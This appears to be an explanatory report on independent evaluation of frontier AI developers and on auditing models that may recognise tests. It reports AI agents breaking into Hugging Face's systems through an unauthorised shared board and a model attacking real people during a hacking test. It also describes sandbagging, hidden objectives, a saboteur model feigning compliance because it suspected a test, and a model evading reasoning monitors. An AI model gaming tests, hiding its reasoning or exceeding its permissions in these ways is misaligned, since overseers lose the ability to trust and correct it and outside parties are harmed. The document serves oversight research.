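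According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

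Readers can examine those figures, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to rely on METR's judgement of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR itself thinks readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

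Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, because faster development elsewhere could increase the danger that METR was studying. However, the same argument would justify hiding almost anything that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic would profit from hiding it anyway. Outsiders can't judge whether the redactions were justified without seeing what the company removed.

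Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had set a higher standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that companies' claims about safety are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists who don't profit from AI could help write safety standards, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, but METR's November report still fell well short of what she wanted.

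The report was still more than a favour to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast research was accelerating. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, when a company might especially want to avoid criticism. METR's ability to publish its disagreement at such a time is fairly good evidence that it can publish unwelcome conclusions, even if it can't always publish the material supporting them.

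Inside access also led METR to a higher figure for acceleration than the 1.7 times Anthropic had publicly reported when it released a model called Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that were not yet on sale. Under a ban like the one in Transluce's agreement, an evaluator couldn't have published a result based on those models.

### Talking to employees

Critics of OpenAI's programme object most to the rules about employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read the company's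 internal Slack messages. METR, by contrast, at least saw the results of informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, though METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

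The requirement for official statements has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But the rule gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to report a problem may not want the company to know about the conversation.

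Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know that a safeguard has failed. If evaluators interview 15 employees at random, they have a 14% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If each of the ten instead has a 10% chance of approaching the evaluators independently, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one comes forward falls to 10%. Evaluators would choose interviewees more carefully than this, but they can't easily target a problem they haven't heard of.

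In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

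Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence would be in confidential personnel and security records. A company does need to punish employees who misuse secrets. But Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the July attack, so his dismissal could discourage others from taking on that role even if OpenAI had good grounds. With a written rule about what employees may tell evaluators, an honest employee would know what was safe to say, and the company could punish a real leak without appearing to retaliate.

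After OpenAI announced its programme, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but he agrees that the programme doesn't meet the promise.

Anthropic's critics are more worried that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that they can't check everything, but they can answer a limited question well, as METR did with a smaller team in the autumn, if their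 report makes clear which parts of the company they didn't examine. METR has said its report on the embedded work will do so, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators have an easier starting point after something has gone wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

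On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The investigators would read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study whether the training had encouraged the behaviour, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then investigated the attack. METR, which doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, published its findings on 26 August.

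About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed an agent's reason to attack the scoring system.

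The investigation resembled a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it started with a specific suspicion and a known place to look. It also had two advantages that chemical inspectors rarely get. The agents had left a written record of what they did and some of their reasoning, and the victim had its own records, so OpenAI could not easily have hidden the attack or made it look much smaller.

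METR could also show readers more than it could in November, probably because a transcript of an agent breaking into a server reveals much less about how to build a better model than data on training does. It published an account of its methods, though not its code or the prompts it used to analyse the transcripts. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the published evidence about as well as she can.

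OpenAI still controlled most of the records and could have refused to cooperate. American air accident investigators, by comparison, can compel an airline to provide documents and witnesses. Somebody also has to notice an incident before it can be investigated. In this case the victim was a technology company with its own security staff, and a small business might never have found out. METR is now investigating cases in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into the systems of other organisations.

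### What the law adds

None of these evaluators has a legal right to enter an AI company. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to set up internal controls, create a board committee and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

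A weak written promise can also replace a stronger informal one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI described its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which doesn't require employee-like access.

The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

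The Commission chooses its own experts, so a company can't replace one who criticizes it. But the Commission's powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, and may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The law is therefore weakest for roughly the same models as Transluce's agreement, those that nobody outside the company can buy.

American states have moved more slowly towards audits. Annual audits of AI developers begin in Illinois in 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. It also protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it may not protect an employee who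 goes to METR or Apollo first.

Two other California bills dealt with auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, limited their conflicts of interest and let the public report misconduct. The bills would have worked better together, since a certificate that protects a company in court should come from an auditor who can lose the right to issue it. California also expected advice from a group of experts in November 2026.

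### Standards for evaluators

Evaluators have started to write their own minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets conditions including independence, access and openness about how an evaluation was done. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did this in the same format, readers could easily see whether a team had chosen whom to interview or worked from an approved list.

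In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Apollo's terms at OpenAI include another useful principle, that a company may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This will be hard to enforce because unfavourable evidence is often also confidential, but an evaluator can at least say when a redaction has weakened a criticism.

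In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is close to the limited access for a limited time that companies already allowed. The highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty, even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Transluce's six-week pilot seems close to the bottom of this scale and METR's work at Anthropic somewhat higher. Neither comes near the top, where an auditor could not let the company decide which systems to open.

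Such levels could stop a company from presenting a brief test as a full audit. But they would not make anyone choose a higher level, and a company that pays for its own audit has a reason to prefer a cheap one.

### Who selects, pays, rechecks and publishes

In each voluntary arrangement, the company selects its evaluator. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who will work there, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible. States can also refuse particular IAEA inspectors, but Iran used that right in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones. OpenAI could reduce suspicion that it is excluding the most capable evaluators by giving a reason for each rejection and letting Transluce publish the number of rejections.

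Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random. Few firms know how to examine an AI company's models, but a lottery among even three or four qualified groups would prevent the company from rewarding the most agreeable one. A public body could also choose the auditor, as the European Commission can.

Payment arrangements vary more. METR and Transluce take no money from the companies they assess, though OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and companies give METR free access to their models. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Taking no money from the companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR's other research also depends on access to new models, which a company could withhold after a critical report.

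Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The two also run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron, which it also audited, is a good reason to agree.

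*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than this arrangement. A common fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial, and AI companies could set one up without a new law by each contributing a fixed share of their revenue. One advantage Accenture has over a nonprofit is that it can hire hundreds of people. Goodfire's position is harder to classify. It reportedly declined when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

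Rechecking is the weakest part of the new system. METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic, so no other outsider can repeat its work on the same terms. The companies could let a second evaluator examine a random sample of the redacted evidence. If a report rested on ten hidden findings and three were unsound, a second evaluator who checked two of the ten at random would have a 53% chance of discovering at least one of the unsound ones. Repeating a test on a saved version of a model should be fairly easy. Judgements are harder to recheck, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. A second evaluator could still tell the public whether METR's reading was reasonable, without revealing the evidence.

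The right to publish is stronger. METR can publish over Anthropic's objections, while Transluce has editorial control apart from OpenAI's redactions and the ban on internal models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has authority over the company and will read the parts the public can't see, but it belongs to the organisation under inspection. A regulator could also receive the complete findings in confidence, as bank supervisors do, and would have the power to make the company act on them.

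## Testing an AI model that may behave differently when tested

Even evaluators with access to every file at OpenAI or Anthropic could not be certain how the company's newest model would behave. It may have a dangerous tendency that nobody at the company has noticed, so even an honest developer can describe the model inaccurately.

### Why the files don't answer the question

Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.3 70B, a model that consists mainly of 70 billion numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly made small changes to these numbers to improve the model's answers, and each behaviour now depends on a vast number of them at once. Programmers didn't write rules such as "refuse to help a burglar", and no single parameter stands for one. Researchers can identify some recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity, but they can't yet work out from the file everything the model will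 do.

Auditors can't try every possible message either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible 20-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limited number of questions can show that a fault exists but can't guarantee there is none.

A model can pass a test and misbehave later without having anything like a human intention. Training may have made it respond differently to test-like messages than to ordinary ones, much as Volkswagen's software ran its engines differently in the laboratory.

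### What each kind of access can show

In January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could mostly just send questions and read the answers, which is called black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that month that auditors also need white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to its training data, documents and the company's own test results. Leading models have since begun to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives auditors another source of evidence.

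| What auditors can examine | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That the model can do something, or has misbehaved | What it does in situations nobody tried |
| Reasoning text | Why the model acted as it did, if the text reflects the real calculation | Steps that never appear in the text |
| Parameters and internal activity | Information the model uses but doesn't mention, and abilities that return after a little extra training | Which aims, if any, guide it overall |
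| Training data and records | Where a behaviour came from, and how the developer reacted to it | How the model will act somewhere new |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' political opinions. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but a different question might produce a different result. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. Casper and colleagues note that finding no difference would be much stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to either group.

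Companies worry that such access could leak their models. To reduce that risk, auditors can use a software version of managed access, in which they run their analyses on the company's own computers but cannot copy the parameters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an audit because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives evidence about the system itself rather than its documentation. These reasons still hold, but the paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", which is hard to maintain if a model can recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

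### Audits with a planted secret

Nobody knows what a real model may be hiding, so researchers test auditors on models they have given a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

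Three of the teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data for suspicious passages, looked for telling concepts in the model's internal activity, and used unusual prompts to draw out information. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim. This fits the argument for deeper access, but only one team had such limited access, and it may have failed for reasons specific to that team.

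People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic's researchers later gave the same challenge to agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts and tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The training-data search and the internal tools mattered most, which makes it more likely that access explained the human teams' results too. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

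A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

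| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that began the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

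The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier targets, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they added little or nothing on the other targets. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the agent rarely used it, couldn't tell the useful evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

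This weakens the claim that white-box access is always better, at least with the tools of early 2026. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, since none of the tools searched the training data, and the best black-box tools required more control over the model than an ordinary user has. Internal methods have also improved. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on, trained on models with known behaviours, that makes a model report what it learned in training. The add-on outperformed all the earlier tools on the same 56 models.

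Auditors did much worse when the people who prepared the models tried hard to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot deliberate underperformance, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The auditing team spent 160 working hours on them and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the underperformers and wrongly flagged the other three models, some of which had harmless quirks that looked suspicious.

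In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. A single worked example was enough to restore the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. Taylor and colleagues note that real cases might be easier to detect than models built to deceive. They also say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a general success rate. For now, they recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance, which was easier than identifying the models that had it.

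Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind test of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor read some of them. The auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

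The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid it. If 21 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07. A person who reads the highest-scoring conversations first will find the sabotage almost immediately.

### How often models recognise a test

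Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, looking in its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, or showing it a conversation and asking whether the conversation was a test.

The first method is the simplest, and it has revealed large increases. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

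Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, says that internal signs of suspecting a test appeared in about 29% of test conversations. Of individual turns, 7.6% showed clear awareness of some kind, but the model expressed it in only 1.1%, so someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of these cases.

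*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the third method on 12 models. The researchers collected 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked each model up to five questions about them, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

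Li and colleagues regard a model's score when asked whether it is being tested as an upper limit on its awareness of tests, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. A set of questions that works well for one model can also make another look much less aware than it is.

Even imperfect recognition of tests can badly distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests but mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.8% of real conversations. An auditor who runs 500 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't tell tests from real conversations and misbehaved in 0.8% of both, that chance would be only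 2%.

Anthropic has tried to remove the problem by suppressing the internal activity linked to the model's awareness that it is being tested. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, and had little effect on other results. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But the model may also recognise harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, in which case that suspicion would help it recognise them in real use too.

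Models often make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. In one part of the study by Li and colleagues, six models judged real coding sessions and called them tests about half the time. Asking the models directly about testing may have encouraged this error, but it has also appeared in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a hacking test that the government body ran in July, during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

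The institute advises developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model described the situation as a simulation in its reasoning, since some models also describe real use that way. A model that attacks a hospital's computers because it mistakes them for a simulation does as much damage as one that knows they are real.

Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem has become. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test's exact settings, but he also saw fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals. Both can be right, since Mallen was describing today's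 models and Selsam was describing a trend.

### Reading a model's reasoning

One of the saboteur models in Anthropic's blind test shows why auditors value reasoning text. An imaginary employee ordered it to release another AI model without permission, and it refused. But in its reasoning text, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company and considered that refusing might earn trust if the situation was a test. An auditor who couldn't read that text would probably have counted the refusal in the model's favour.

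In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

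OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast puts Astra's score for such control at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being noticed, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks as well.

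OpenAI notes, however, that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

The fall in warnings is probably partly a real improvement, since OpenAI's results in several other tests moved in the same direction. But if the reviewing system relied on reasoning text, warnings could also have fallen partly because the text revealed less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic had noticed in June that Mythos 5's reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

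### Looking at the whole training run

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), from the nonprofit Apollo Research, proposes that outsiders examine versions of a model saved during training. A harmful tendency might be visible in an early version but not in the finished model, if by then the model has learned to misbehave only when it won't be caught and its reasoning has become too hard to follow. Apollo is "very uncertain" how often this would happen but thinks it likely enough to justify the checks.

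It suggests three steps, in order of how deep they go:

1. Outsiders test the saved versions, or send their tests to the developer to run.
2. They inspect the training data and the system of rewards, to find out whether training encouraged the behaviour.
3. They review a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The log matters because developers fix what their tests reveal. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing an audit, and after each failure the developer makes changes that don't fix the flaw. The model then has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An auditor who sees only the final success will trust the model far more than one who also knows about the earlier failures.

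Like seals and cameras in a nuclear store, these records cover the time between inspections. Outsiders could also start checking during training, so the checks need not delay a release. The main obstacle is secrecy. Apollo thinks a developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers, but an idea that fits into one sentence is much harder to protect once an outsider has learned it.

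### What carries over from arms control

Unannounced visits work against a state because it can't prepare for a date it doesn't know. Hiding the date makes no difference to a model, so the equivalent is a test that looks like ordinary work. A model's behaviour is likely to change less when a test closely resembles normal use. Auditors can mix such tests into real tasks at random, or replay real tasks, as OpenAI did.

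Independent measurements can also be used to test AI models, if they are in fact independent. One Anthropic assessment combined reports from trial users, monitoring of the company's internal use, a review of training data and automated audits. A model's answers and reasoning text can mislead in the same way because the model produces both. Training data and the model's internal activity are more useful as a second check because they don't depend on what the model writes.

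Records of actual use are harder to distort than tests. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about three in 10,000, assuming they would recognise it. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have 3,000 cases among them, so reviewing a sample works better for ruling out common problems than rare ones.

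Declarations are more difficult because a developer can't list everything its model might do, the way a government can list its missiles. Without a list, there is nothing to draw a random sample from. As a partial substitute, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for example that they have considered every serious threat and brought out the model's full abilities. An auditor can challenge an assumption even when nobody can list the behaviours it covers, though Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well.

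Testers also have no true equivalent of the neutrons that reveal plutonium, and the nearest thing is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern such as deception in a model's internal activity. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a probe correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms over harmless quirks. Researchers don't know whether deception looks the same in every model, whereas physicists know why plutonium emits neutrons.

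The deterrence condition from arms control assumes that a party weighs its gain from cheating against the penalty if caught, which a model may not do. When a developer retrains a model after a bad test, the retraining changes the model itself, not just its incentives, and may remove the behaviour or only the signs that the test detected. Penalties make more sense for the developer, which can decide to test more thoroughly or delay a release.

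### An inspected party that can be copied

Auditors can make a thousand copies of an AI model, ask each one a different question and start again the next day, a large advantage over nuclear inspectors, who can't do this with a country. The *AuditBench* comparison tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 attempts at each combination. That made more than 11,600 investigations, several times the number of inspections the IAEA carried out in 1987.

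Auditors can also use copies of a model to run controlled experiments. They can take a conversation in which the model misbehaved, change one detail and run it again hundreds of times. If the misbehaviour stops when the user's name looks less invented, they have learned that the model was responding to the name. Weapons inspectors cannot rerun events this way, so they will never know whether Saddam Hussein would have opened his palaces if nobody had been trying to overthrow him.

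This advantage is large, and it may eventually make models easier to verify than states. But if a model recognises a test, evaluators can run that test on a thousand copies and still learn little about what the model does elsewhere. Tests can also miss rare triggers. If one message in a million sets off a dangerous behaviour, 10,000 realistic tests have only about a 1% chance of including one, while a service that handles ten million messages a day will receive about ten.

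When a model may not show a behaviour during testing, Casper and colleagues suggest changing its internal activity directly to see whether it can produce that behaviour. Testers then don't have to guess the message that triggers it. Current tools can't do this reliably, but no treaty inspector has ever had a comparable option.
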